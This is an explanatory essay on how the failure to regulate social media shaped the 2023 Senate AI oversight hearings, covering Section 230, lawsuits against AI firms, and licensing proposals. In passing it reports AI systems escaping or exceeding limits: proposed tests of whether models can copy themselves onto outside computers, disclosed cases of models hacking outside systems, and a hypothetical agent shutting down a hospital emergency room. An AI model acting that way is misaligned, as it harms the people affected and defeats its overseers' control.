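# How Congress's failure to regulate social media framed the Senate's AI oversight hearings

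## What senators said Congress got wrong on social media

In 2023 the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held three hearings on how the United States should oversee artificial intelligence. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the most senior senator from the minority party. ChatGPT had been open to the public for less than six months when the hearings began, and Congress had passed no general law on AI. The two senators and several colleagues used social media as a precedent. They said Congress had faced a similar choice then, had chosen badly, and should choose differently for AI.

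The witnesses at the 16 May hearing were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University known for his criticism of current AI methods. Blumenthal opened by playing a recording in what seemed to be his own voice. ChatGPT had written the words, and software trained on his Senate speeches had generated the voice. He then said himself that "we had the same choice when we faced social media" and that Congress "failed to seize that moment", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

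On 25 July the subcommittee heard Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Quebec and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Much of that session concerned dangers with no counterpart in the social media debate. Amodei, for example, warned that AI might within two or three years help many more people carry out biological attacks. On 12 September the subcommittee heard William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; and Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University. By then Blumenthal and Hawley had a written framework for legislation, and witnesses were also drawing the comparison with social media. Smith urged everyone to "learn from the experience the whole world had with social media", according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight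 of A.I.* (2025).

### Section 230

Much of the comparison rests on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. A newspaper that prints a libellous letter can be liable for it along with the letter's author. If a user posts the same libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but not Facebook. Another provision protects services that remove material in good faith. Section 230 does not protect services from federal criminal prosecution or copyright claims.

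In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a user's post because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A company that tried to clean up its forums therefore ran a greater legal risk than one that ignored them, and Congress passed the law to remove that disincentive. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor who testified to the subcommittee in March 2023, called it a "good Samaritan law for the internet", as Hendrix (2023) recorded in *Transcript*. She argued that many courts later read a single sentence of the law as immunity from almost every claim about almost any content, which left platforms with no legal reason to restrict harmful material and a commercial reason to promote it.

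Courts have not always gone that far. Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist at the same hearing, described *Lemmon v. Snap*, a case about a 2017 crash that killed three Wisconsin teenagers. They had been using a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed, which reached 123 miles an hour. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the parents' suit proceed because it challenged the product's design, not anything a user had posted.

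A company that loses the immunity can also still win the lawsuit. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the case that prompted the March hearing, the family of a student killed by Islamic State gunmen in Paris in 2015 sued Google over YouTube's recommendations of the group's videos. When the subcommittee met, the Supreme Court had heard argument but had not ruled. It ruled on 18 May, two days after Altman testified, and declined to interpret Section 230 because the family's underlying claim looked too weak to succeed even without the immunity.

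### Where the comparison came from

Blumenthal and Hawley were already concerned about social media before they turned to AI. In 2021 Blumenthal chaired another subcommittee's hearings on Instagram's effects on teenagers, where Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, testified about internal documents she had disclosed. At the March 2023 hearing he recalled wanting to repeal Section 230 about fifteen years earlier, when he was Connecticut's attorney general. He said his staff had objected that it was "the Bible of the internet". Hawley, who had filed a brief in *Gonzalez*, wanted to give victims "their day in court". Ten weeks after the March hearing, he asked Altman why Congress should not let people sue AI companies too.

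That history gave the two men detailed knowledge of the platforms' record. It also meant they had a view of the problem, and part of a solution, before they had examined AI.

Senators were also still trying to pass social media legislation. In his May statement, Blumenthal mentioned the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, first introduced in 2022. The bill would give social media platforms duties toward minors. In July 2023, Blackburn told the witnesses she hoped it would leave committee that week. The full Senate passed it 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024, but the House never held a floor vote, and the bill expired when that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. In August 2026, a Senate committee unanimously approved it and sent it to the floor, according to *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026).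 The House had by then passed its own bill, and the two chambers still had to settle their differences.

A bill that almost no senator opposed had gone more than four years without becoming law, which is good evidence for the senators' complaint about Congress. It is also a reason to doubt that agreement between the parties on AI would quickly produce a law.

### What the senators meant by failure

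The senators accused Congress of several different failures on social media and moved freely between them. Three of the senators who made these criticisms in May, Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham and Cory Booker, sat on the full Judiciary Committee but not on the subcommittee, and attended as guests.

The senators' plainest criticism was that Congress had given social media companies legal immunity. Blumenthal said in May that AI companies and their clients should be liable when they cause harm, and he cited Section 230 as a past mistake. Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, said Congress had decided to "absolve the industry from liability for a period of time" to give a new business breathing space, though Section 230 has no expiry date. He said child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales followed. "I don't want to repeat that mistake again," he said. Graham,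 a South Carolina Republican, told a story about a mother who tells a company three times that bullies are using its app to torment her child. The company's terms of use promise to prevent bullying, but nobody replies. The child kills herself, and the family cannot sue. "Do you all agree we don't want to do that again?" he asked, and Altman said yes.

Senators also said Congress had acted too late. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's July transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), Blumenthal says the mistake on social media was to "delay and disregard the dangers". His office highlighted that line in its press release, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In September he warned that AI would be harder to contain than social media "if we let this horse get out of the barn". Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said in May that Congress had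 "demonstrably failed" to regulate social media companies and must not be as late with generative AI, systems that produce new text, images, audio or video on request. Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota said in July that Congress "didn't get ahead" on Section 230 and similar matters, and that this had led to children reaching fentanyl dealers online, lost privacy, and small businesses being pushed down the search rankings.

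Durbin said the Senate's founders had designed it to "slow things down", and he called its record on fast-moving technology humbling. If he was right, the delay over social media came from the Senate's design, which even a determined subcommittee could not correct, and that design could also slow the Senate's response to AI.

Blumenthal also faulted reliance on voluntary action by companies, though his position hardened over the summer. In May he told the industry that it need not wait for Congress, and hoped for "voluntary action such as we've seen lacking in many social media platforms". Four days before the July hearing, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as security testing and transparency. At the hearing, Blumenthal praised the step and then called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". Later that afternoon he said that "we can't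 rely on private companies to police themselves".

Hawley made the same complaint in September, when he learned that children could use Microsoft's Bing chatbot from about the age of 13. He asked Smith to raise the age limit, but Smith would not commit to it. Smith said an eighth grader might want help with algebra, and that Microsoft could learn from real users and fix faults within hours or days. "I don't want 13-year-olds to be your guinea pig," Hawley replied, adding that this had happened with social media.

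Senators also said Congress had left power with a few companies. "It's all the same players," Hawley said in July, naming Google, Microsoft and Meta. He pressed Amodei on Google's reported investment of $300 million in Anthropic, for a stake of at least 10 percent, and Amodei agreed that the figures sounded broadly correct. Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, had raised the matter in May, when he called the "massive corporate concentration" on the internet terrifying and pointed to Microsoft's backing of OpenAI. In September Hawley said that thirty years earlier Congress had "basically outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world". But Google began in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, so neither existed in 1993 or when Congress later wrote Section 230. A fair but different criticism is that Congress did little as they grew into giants under a law it had meant for much smaller firms.

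Two of these complaints are in tension. Congress acted early in 1996, on an industry it barely knew, and several senators now regard the result as its worst mistake. Acting early is therefore not enough. It also matters what the law does and whether Congress revisits it when the industry changes. Klobuchar came closest to making this point when she said Congress did some things "for maybe good reasons at the time" and "then didn't do anything".

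John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, worried about the opposite error. He asked the May witnesses to suppose that many members of Congress did not understand AI, and that this might not stop them from "plunging in with enthusiasm" and damaging the technology. In September he still thought Congress was far from ready to write a well-designed bill, and he expected "baby steps".

The emphasis shifted when the subcommittee took up journalism on 10 January 2024. Santoni Vicens (2024) reported in *The Future of Journalism* that most witnesses and members seemed to agree that copyright law covers AI, but debated whether it protects journalists effectively. Blumenthal stressed that rights need remedies. According to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing Oversight of AI and the Future of Journalism*, he opened with the decline of local reporting, including the loss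 of a third of newspapers in twenty years, and named AI as one contributor. In May 2023 he had spoken of acting "before the threats and the risks become real", but now he was describing harm already under way. The grievance dated from the earlier debate over platforms. Klobuchar had already told Altman about her bill to let news organisations bargain with Google and Facebook, and he had conceded that "round one of the internet" had not been great for the press. Blumenthal's demand for remedies also echoed Hawley, who had said in July that rights mean nothing to people who cannot get into court to enforce them.

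### The argument in steps

No senator set the argument out in order. Assembled from what they said, it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. *Congress's choices about social media caused the harms or made them worse.* The senators had many examples of injured people whom Section 230 had kept out of court. The premise needs something more, namely that lawsuits or earlier rules would have prevented a good part of the injury. Coons, while blaming Congress for "serious harms", allowed that these were harms "that we don't fully understand".

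2. *AI is similar to social media in the respects that matter.* The similarity has to lie in whatever made the earlier choices harmful, such as companies that profit while others bear the damage, or products that spread faster than Congress can legislate. It is not enough that some of the same firms are involved. Altman disputed the premise on the first day, telling Klobuchar that "this is not social media".

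3. *Different choices are available and would work better.* Congress must be able to write such rules and pass them, and the rules must do more good than harm. KOSA's history bears on the passing, and Kennedy's doubts on the writing.

4. *Congress should therefore deny AI companies immunity and act early.* The two halves of this conclusion can come apart. A reader might accept that injured people should be able to sue AI companies and still doubt that Congress knows enough to regulate the technology in advance, or might want early rules while expecting little from the courts.

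## The lesson from Section 230: make AI companies liable

The senators' first lesson was that Congress had kept injured people out of court once and should not do it again. At the May 2023 hearing, they discussed three ways to act on it. Congress could deny AI companies the immunity that Section 230 gives platforms. It could create a private right of action, a statutory right that lets an injured person sue without waiting for a government agency. Or it could impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Senators sometimes conflated these options, but *Gonzalez* showed that removing an immunity does not give anyone a winning claim.

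### "Why don't we just let people sue you?"

Durbin reminded Altman that he had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 does not cover generative AI, and asked what could be learned from the law's history. Altman said he did not know "exactly what the right answer here is", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. He accepted that companies like OpenAI bear a lot of responsibility, but said that users and the firms that build products on its models do too.

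In Graham's story of the bullied child, the mother's three calls matter legally because they gave the company notice of the harm. Before Section 230, a distributor that knew about particular harmful content and left it up could be liable. According to a document published by the Senate Commerce Committee, a 1997 appeals court decision involving America Online ended that liability because the judges read Section 230 as protecting even a company that had notice. Congress could therefore help a mother in her position by restoring liability after notice, without abolishing Section 230.

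Graham then asked Altman whether someone harmed by ChatGPT could sue OpenAI. Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise, though he confirmed that the company was not claiming Section 230's protection. Graham compared AI to a ladder. If it breaks, the buyer can sue the maker, but ladders also have to meet standards, so he went on to discuss licences.

Hawley distrusted the agency that a licensing regime would need, because he thought companies usually end up controlling their regulators. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He proposed a broad federal right of action, with class actions, for anyone harmed by generative AI, including by medical or election misinformation. "Can't people sue us?" Altman replied. Hawley conceded that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, but said no federal statute guaranteed that victims could sue.

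Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits, but he thought Hawley's plan would enrich lawyers and work too slowly, since a case can last a decade. He thought a court could deal with one false statement about one person, but he knew of no good legal way to deal with an actor who produces billions of pieces of misinformation. Hawley asked whether litigation would be slower than Congress and said the threat of a suit was itself powerful. He asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion claim.

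Hawley's reply addresses the complaint about speed better than the complaint about gaps. A company that expects to lose in court may change its product years before any verdict. But it has little reason to expect to lose when the harm is spread across so many people that no one person can prove a loss, as is often the case with election misinformation.

Montgomery offered a middle position, in which IBM wanted to "condition liability on a reasonable care standard", so that a company would be liable for carelessness but not for every bad outcome. Blumenthal called this a duty of care and thought it fitted Hawley's right of action. The two are compatible, since people given the right to sue would then have to prove that the company had not taken reasonable care. Montgomery also pointed out that some law already applies, so a lender that discriminates is responsible whether a person or an AI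 tool made the decision.

### Who is the author of what a chatbot writes?

Section 230's protection covers only information from "another information content provider". The statute defines a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A company that helped develop a statement can therefore also count as its provider and lose protection, even if someone else began it.

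Many courts decide whether a service loses Section 230 immunity by asking whether it materially contributed to what makes the content unlawful. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gave Congress the example of Roommates.com, a roommate-matching site. An appeals court held that the site was immune from claims over what users typed into an open text box. The site was not immune from claims over the search and email tools it had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children, because those tools contributed to the alleged discrimination.

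Marcus had told the senators about a chatbot that falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. If a Facebook user had invented the accusation, that user would be the provider of the content and Section 230 would protect Facebook.

If the lie instead appeared on somebody's website, and a search engine showed a line of it beneath the link, the search engine would probably escape liability too. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, a man complained that Google's results for his name wrongly suggested he was involved in a case of indecency with a child. The court protected Google because Google's automated edits, such as removing spaces and changing the font, had not contributed to the alleged libel.

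The user had presumably only asked the chatbot a question, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had made the accusation in the training data, the text the model learned from. That leaves the company as the source, unless the chatbot itself counts as a separate provider. Eugene Volokh, a law professor quoted in Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026), pointed out that immunity would then leave the victim with no recourse "against anyone".

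A chatbot that summarises a user's post is the hardest case. If the summary faithfully repeats a falsehood in the post, the company can argue that it did little more than a search engine does, but if the summary adds the falsehood, the company looks like its author. In 2023 a man sued Microsoft, alleging that its Bing search engine had mixed facts about him with facts about someone with a similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, reported that a Munich court faced the same kind of error three years later. Google's AI summaries had tied two publishers to scams by drawing connections that none of the linked sources made, and the court treated the summaries as Google's own content. German courts do not apply Section 230, but an American court would have to ask much the same question about who supplied the falsehood.

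Most prominent figures who have addressed the question favour liability for text that AI invents. Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman who wrote Section 230 with Ron Wyden, now a Democratic senator from Oregon, said in 2023 that the law "will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates the challenged content. Wyden took the same view. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI now generates poetry and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", according to GZERO Media.

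The law professor Jess Miers argued in March 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT. She compared it to a search engine or autocomplete because it responds only when a user prompts it and draws on text that other people wrote. By January 2026 she had changed her mind. She told Reason that chatbots express their developers' editorial choices, which makes the developers at least partial creators of the output, so Section 230 doesn't protect them. She still thought it hard to justify liability when a user deliberately defeats reasonable safeguards, and wanted a new immunity designed for AI.

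The Congressional Research Service expected Section 230's application to vary by product, because some AI products work more like search engines and others more like authors. That reading of the cases is sound, and it gives the professor Marcus described a strong argument against Section 230 immunity, though he would still have to prove libel.

### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill on 14 June 2023, four weeks after the hearing. Hawley said Congress could not "make the same mistakes with generative AI", according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023). The bill, the U.S. Senate's *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (2023), had one operative clause and one definition. Under the clause, Section 230 would no longer limit any civil claim or criminal charge,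 federal or state, where the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the online service. The bill kept the separate protection for removing objectionable material in good faith. It defined generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data.

Hawley's office said the bill would empower injured Americans to sue. But the bill contained no private right of action and no duty of care, so a plaintiff would still have needed a claim under existing law. It was much narrower than the measure Hawley had raised with Altman.

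On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats. He said it would make technology companies "liable like any other company", according to his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023). Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, which is hostile to both men, quotes the exchange. Cruz complained that no committee had debated the bill or heard testimony on it, and he feared that "unleashing trial lawyers" on AI would help China. Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once favoured simply letting people sue the big technology companies. Cruz said he still did, if Congress aimed the liability at particular conduct. The bill never left committee and died on 3 January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *US S1993* (2023).

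One objection to the bill was that it was unnecessary. If Cox and Wyden were right that their own law didn't cover chatbots, the bill took away a protection that chatbots had never had. But judges don't have to follow what legislators say about their law decades later, and in 2023 no court had decided the question, which Marcus had told Hawley was "not solid". A short clause confirming that companies can be held liable for what their models generate would have been of some use in case a court ruled otherwise. Some people wanted Congress to do the opposite. *Generative AI Is the Next Challenge for Section 230* (2023), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, urged it to extend the immunity to AI-generated content to prevent a flood of lawsuits.

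The stronger objection was that the bill went well beyond that. In a letter published by the R Street Institute (2023), ten organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, complained that the definition could cover autocomplete and perhaps spellcheckers. They described a musician who writes libellous lyrics and uses an AI tool to sing them. The toolmaker would lose its immunity even though the musician wrote every word. They also worried about state legislation such as a 2023 Texas bill that would have made services liable for letting residents see information about obtaining abortion pills. Section 230 would have blocked it, but they argued that Hawley's bill would have let Texas enforce such a law against any service that used generative AI to moderate its posts.

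The signatories stretched their reading of the bill when they said it would make almost any website liable for almost everything on it. The bill would have removed immunity only where AI was part of the conduct behind the claim, and a company without immunity can still win in court. But the Congressional Research Service also read the bill as covering any claim that involved a service's own use of generative AI, as well as claims against the makers of AI products. Much of Section 230's value comes from ending weak cases early, and a plaintiff could have avoided early dismissal by plausibly alleging that AI played some part. Congress could have met the objection by removing immunity only where the AI's output was itself the unlawful content.

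### What the courts did without Congress

Altman had asked at the hearing whether people could already sue AI companies. Within weeks, in June 2023, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia because a journalist had received ChatGPT output stating that Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won in May 2025 without relying on Section 230. The judge found that the journalist had not believed the output, that Walters had not shown OpenAI to be at fault, and that he had suffered no damage. A person can therefore take an AI company to court, as Hawley wanted, and still lose under ordinary libel law.

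Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she sued the company and Google, which had close ties to it, in a federal court in Florida. Fortune (2025) reported that Character Technologies did not raise Section 230 as a defence. The company relied mainly on the First Amendment, arguing that users have a right to receive the chatbot's words.

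On 21 May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also allowed claims under product liability law, which makes manufacturers and sellers responsible for defective products. She treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She kept Google in the case partly as an alleged component manufacturer.

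Eric Goldman, a law professor who specialises in internet law, attacked almost all of this in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thought it obvious that words strung together are speech. He called the line between an app's defects and its expression illusory, because nobody can describe the defects without describing what the app communicates. He has a point where the alleged defect is that a character seems too human. He is less convincing on a missing button for reporting abuse, which a company could add without changing anything a character says. The ruling did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true, because the judge had to assume they were. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

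Other suits have followed on the same basis. A Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California state court, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. He did not need a new federal right of action to sue.

The argument in *Lemmon v. Snap*, that a company must answer for its own design, has since won before a jury. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent for harming a young woman's mental health and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Her lawyers blamed features the companies had built, such as endless scrolling, rather than individual posts. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties in a consumer protection case, in which the state's attorney general accused the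 company of misleading the public about dangers to children. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta also asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict under Section 230, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms.

These verdicts weaken the senators' simplest account of what went wrong. Hawley had told the Senate that technology companies were "absolutely immune for anything and everything they do", but two juries held Meta liable while Section 230 was still in force. Still, the verdicts came thirty years after Congress passed the law, and the Los Angeles plaintiff framed her case around design partly to get around it. The bereaved mother Graham described, who complains that a company ignored the bullies' messages, would still struggle to hold that company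 liable. The senators' claim is stronger if it starts from Franks's complaint that courts read the law too broadly, and blames Congress for leaving that reading in place for most of three decades.

Judges are now narrowing Section 230 themselves. In August 2026 a federal appeals court held in *California v. Meta* that a company denied its protection cannot appeal immediately and must first defend the case. Cope (2026) warned in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, that this would expose services of every size to long and costly litigation over users' speech. For Hawley, that cost is part of the purpose of liability, because he wanted the threat of lawsuits to change companies' behaviour.

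### From chatbots to agents

Most of these plaintiffs relied on state law, which a federal statute could displace. On 4 February 2026, days before Section 230's thirtieth anniversary, a coalition sent the Senate's leaders a letter, published by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The coalition urged them not to create "a new shield for Big Tech" by broadly preempting state AI laws. The comparison with Section 230 is fair if preemption would also stop ordinary injury claims. A narrower law that displaced only certain state rules, such as those on safety testing, would still allow cases like Garcia's.

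Durbin and Hawley had by then returned to a federal right to sue. Their AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court. Plaintiffs could allege defective design or a failure to warn, among other things. The bill is much closer to what Hawley proposed in 2023 than the Section 230 bill was, because it creates grounds to sue rather than only removing a defence.

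Hawley announced another liability bill in September 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside systems. It concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. On 30 September he chaired a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on them, as described in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). His bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and would make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to both. Section 230 has little to do with such cases because the harm, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's emergency room, does not come from published content.

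Two Republicans on the subcommittee, Rick Scott of Florida and Joni Ernst of Iowa, stressed the need to keep up with China, as Cruz had in 2023. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that much of the law they needed already existed. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and state courts can apply judge-made common law to new kinds of injury. He saw a smaller role for criminal law, because hacking offences may require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders.

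Ohm also asked Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, which would make them pay for harm without proof that they had been careless. Hawley's test is much more favorable to the companies because it requires recklessness, which usually means ignoring a known risk. Recklessness is harder to prove than a lack of reasonable care, the standard IBM had been willing to accept in 2023. The hospital would need evidence of what the developer knew and disregarded. Strict liability would remove that requirement, but the hospital would still have to prove that the agent caused the damage, which may be difficult when one company built the model, another turned it into an agent and a third gave it the task.

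## The lesson from delay: licences, a regulator and early rules

Even under strict liability, the hospital could sue only after the rogue agent had caused damage. The senators' second lesson was that Congress had waited too long to regulate social media, which implied that rules for AI should apply before harm occurs. This led to a proposal at the May 2023 hearing for a licensing regime, under which a company would need government permission to develop or release certain AI systems, and the government could revoke that permission.

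Graham did most to connect Congress's failure on social media with licensing for AI. He said he wanted to learn from the mistakes Congress had made with social media, and he listed three ways to protect consumers from any product: statutes, lawsuits and agencies. AI had no statute, he said, and lawsuits might work for AI but had not worked for social media, which left agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses nuclear power plants and governs how companies build them, and Graham wanted a similar agency for AI, "more nimble and smarter than Congress", with the power to take a licence away. Altman agreed with all of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

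When Kennedy asked what rules he would write, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any project above a certain level of capability. Before release, a model would have to pass specific tests, for example on whether it can copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent auditors would check the results. Ossoff asked where the threshold would lie, and Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power that went into a model, though the figure would have to change as methods improved. He preferred to base the threshold on capability, and suggested covering models that can manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

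Congress's delay on social media is a reason to act sooner on AI, but not a reason to choose licences over other early measures, such as a privacy law or a duty to publish test results. Nobody at the hearings suggested that Facebook should have needed a licence before it opened. Such a rule would probably have been unconstitutional, because under the First Amendment the government can rarely require permission before publication. Supporters of licences therefore had to base their case on other industries.

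Marcus chose drug approval as his model. A company that wants to sell a medicine must first persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the benefits outweigh the harms, and he wanted a similar review before anyone released an AI product to 100 million people. But drug companies test a medicine for particular conditions, whereas a chatbot answers whatever its users ask. Marcus himself told the senators that nobody yet knows how to make an AI system recognise everything that counts as harm. Examiners writing a list of tests would face a similar difficulty.

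Booker's example was cars, and he named three federal agencies that regulate them. But American carmakers do not need a safety licence for a new model. They certify for themselves that it meets federal standards, and the regulator can order a recall if it does not. The example therefore supports standards and recalls more than licences. It is also an example of late regulation, because Congress passed the first national car safety law in 1966, 58 years after the Model T went on sale.

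Nuclear power is the clearest precedent for a licence, but a reactor is hard to hide or move. Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the September hearing that even very large models would fit on a big USB drive, and that developers could train them in a data centre anywhere in the world. He thought the government could regulate how people use models far more easily than who creates them.

### Objections to a licence and an agency

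Montgomery, the IBM executive, opposed a new agency. IBM wanted "precision regulation", with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses and no general regulation of the technology. A company using AI in an election, for instance, would have to disclose its data and how well the model performed. She thought existing regulators could do much of this and that waiting for a new one would slow the response to present harms. Graham was incredulous, and when he questioned her, she conceded that some tools might need a licence. She also later told Booker that she could "absolutely" imagine the need for a specialised agency.

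Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, doubted that rules on how AI is used would be enough, because the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. She also could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for such a general technology. When Altman suggested that companies should label AI-generated images, she pointed out that Congress could require labels without licensing anyone, and he agreed. He wanted licences mainly for much more powerful future systems, so his proposal was narrower than Graham's questions implied. It left most of the harms senators had described, such as false polling information, to other rules.

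Hawley worried that companies end up controlling their regulators, a problem known as regulatory capture. Marcus feared a related outcome, in which the government appears to act but the burden of compliance only keeps small competitors out. Altman said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and should spare start-ups, researchers and open-source projects, which publish their models for anyone to use.

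An exemption for small developers would help competition but weaken the safety case for licensing. In September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described an academic who builds a cheap open-source model that does only four things well, one of which might help create a dangerous virus. A threshold based on size would miss that model. Outside the hearings, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. They said that the government could not keep capable models out of the wrong hands because the cost of building them was falling, and that licences would concentrate the industry further. The falling cost is a stronger objection to licensing the development of a model than to licensing its sale to millions of people, because a mass-market company is easy to find.

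Drawing on his career in law enforcement, Blumenthal warned that Congress could create ten new agencies, but without money and scientific expertise "you guys will run circles around them". He reckoned that government regulation had produced five failures for every success. Coons added that existing regulators lacked resources and legal powers. Even so, by the July hearing Blumenthal had concluded that the country needed an AI agency, and he wanted it to fund research into countermeasures as well as write rules, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript.

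### The Blumenthal-Hawley framework

The two senators announced their plan on 8 September 2023. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reported that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of the year. The text from his office has five points.

1. *Licences and a regulator.* Any company building an advanced general-purpose model, with GPT-4 given as the example, or a model for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence they would have to manage risks, test models before release, govern their data and report serious incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

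2. *Legal accountability.* The oversight body and injured people could both take companies to court. Congress would clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI, and would directly prohibit harms such as sexual deepfakes of real people.

3. *National security.* Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and chips to China, Russia and other adversaries.

4. *Transparency.* Developers would disclose information about training data, accuracy and limitations, and give researchers access to data for evaluating models. Users would have a right to know they were dealing with AI, and a public database would record serious failures.

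5. *Consumers and children.* In high-risk uses, companies would have to tell people when AI was making a decision about them and offer a human review. People would control how AI systems used their personal data, and strict limits would apply to generative AI involving children.

Hawley's support for the first point is surprising after what he said about agencies in May. The conflict-of-interest rules and the right to sue partly addressed his worry, since victims could go to court even if the regulator became too friendly with the industry. The framework did less to address Blumenthal's concern, because it contained no budget.

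The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, fully backed licences for models like GPT-4 in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that Congress would have to define key elements of the technology before anyone could license its developers. Ossoff raised the same problem at the September hearing, asking whether a company would need the licence to train a model, to sell access to it or to use it in a product. Smith said a company would need it mostly to deploy a model, and compared the process to aviation, where Boeing cannot sell a new plane to an airline until the government certifies it as safe.

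Smith called a licence "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not sufficient, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. For instance, he did not want to move drug approvals from the FDA to an AI agency, so the FDA would need to learn to assess AI itself. His aviation example also shows that regulators can approve an unsafe product, a limit of licensing he did not mention. Blumenthal cited the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where other countries looked to American regulators to approve a redesign, but those regulators had also certified the original plane before two crashes killed 346 people.

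Hartzog, the Boston University law professor, thought Congress risked settling for half measures such as transparency, efforts to reduce bias, ethical principles, audits and certifications. He considered these necessary but thought they would leave a harmful business model intact. "A checklist is no match for the staggering fortune" available to companies that exploit people's data, he said. He wanted rules on how companies design AI, duties of loyalty and care toward the people affected, and outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. His criticism also applies to the framework's licence, which depended largely on whether a company had the right testing and reporting programmes, so a developer could meet those conditions and still sell a product that Hartzog thinks should not exist.

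His position also fits the senators' account of social media better than licensing does. Hawley complained that platforms profited from children's attention, and a licensed platform could have done the same. Bans are also risky, though, because Congress has to know in advance which practices to ban.

### Early ignorance and late resistance

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, governments can easily change how it develops, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and their customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

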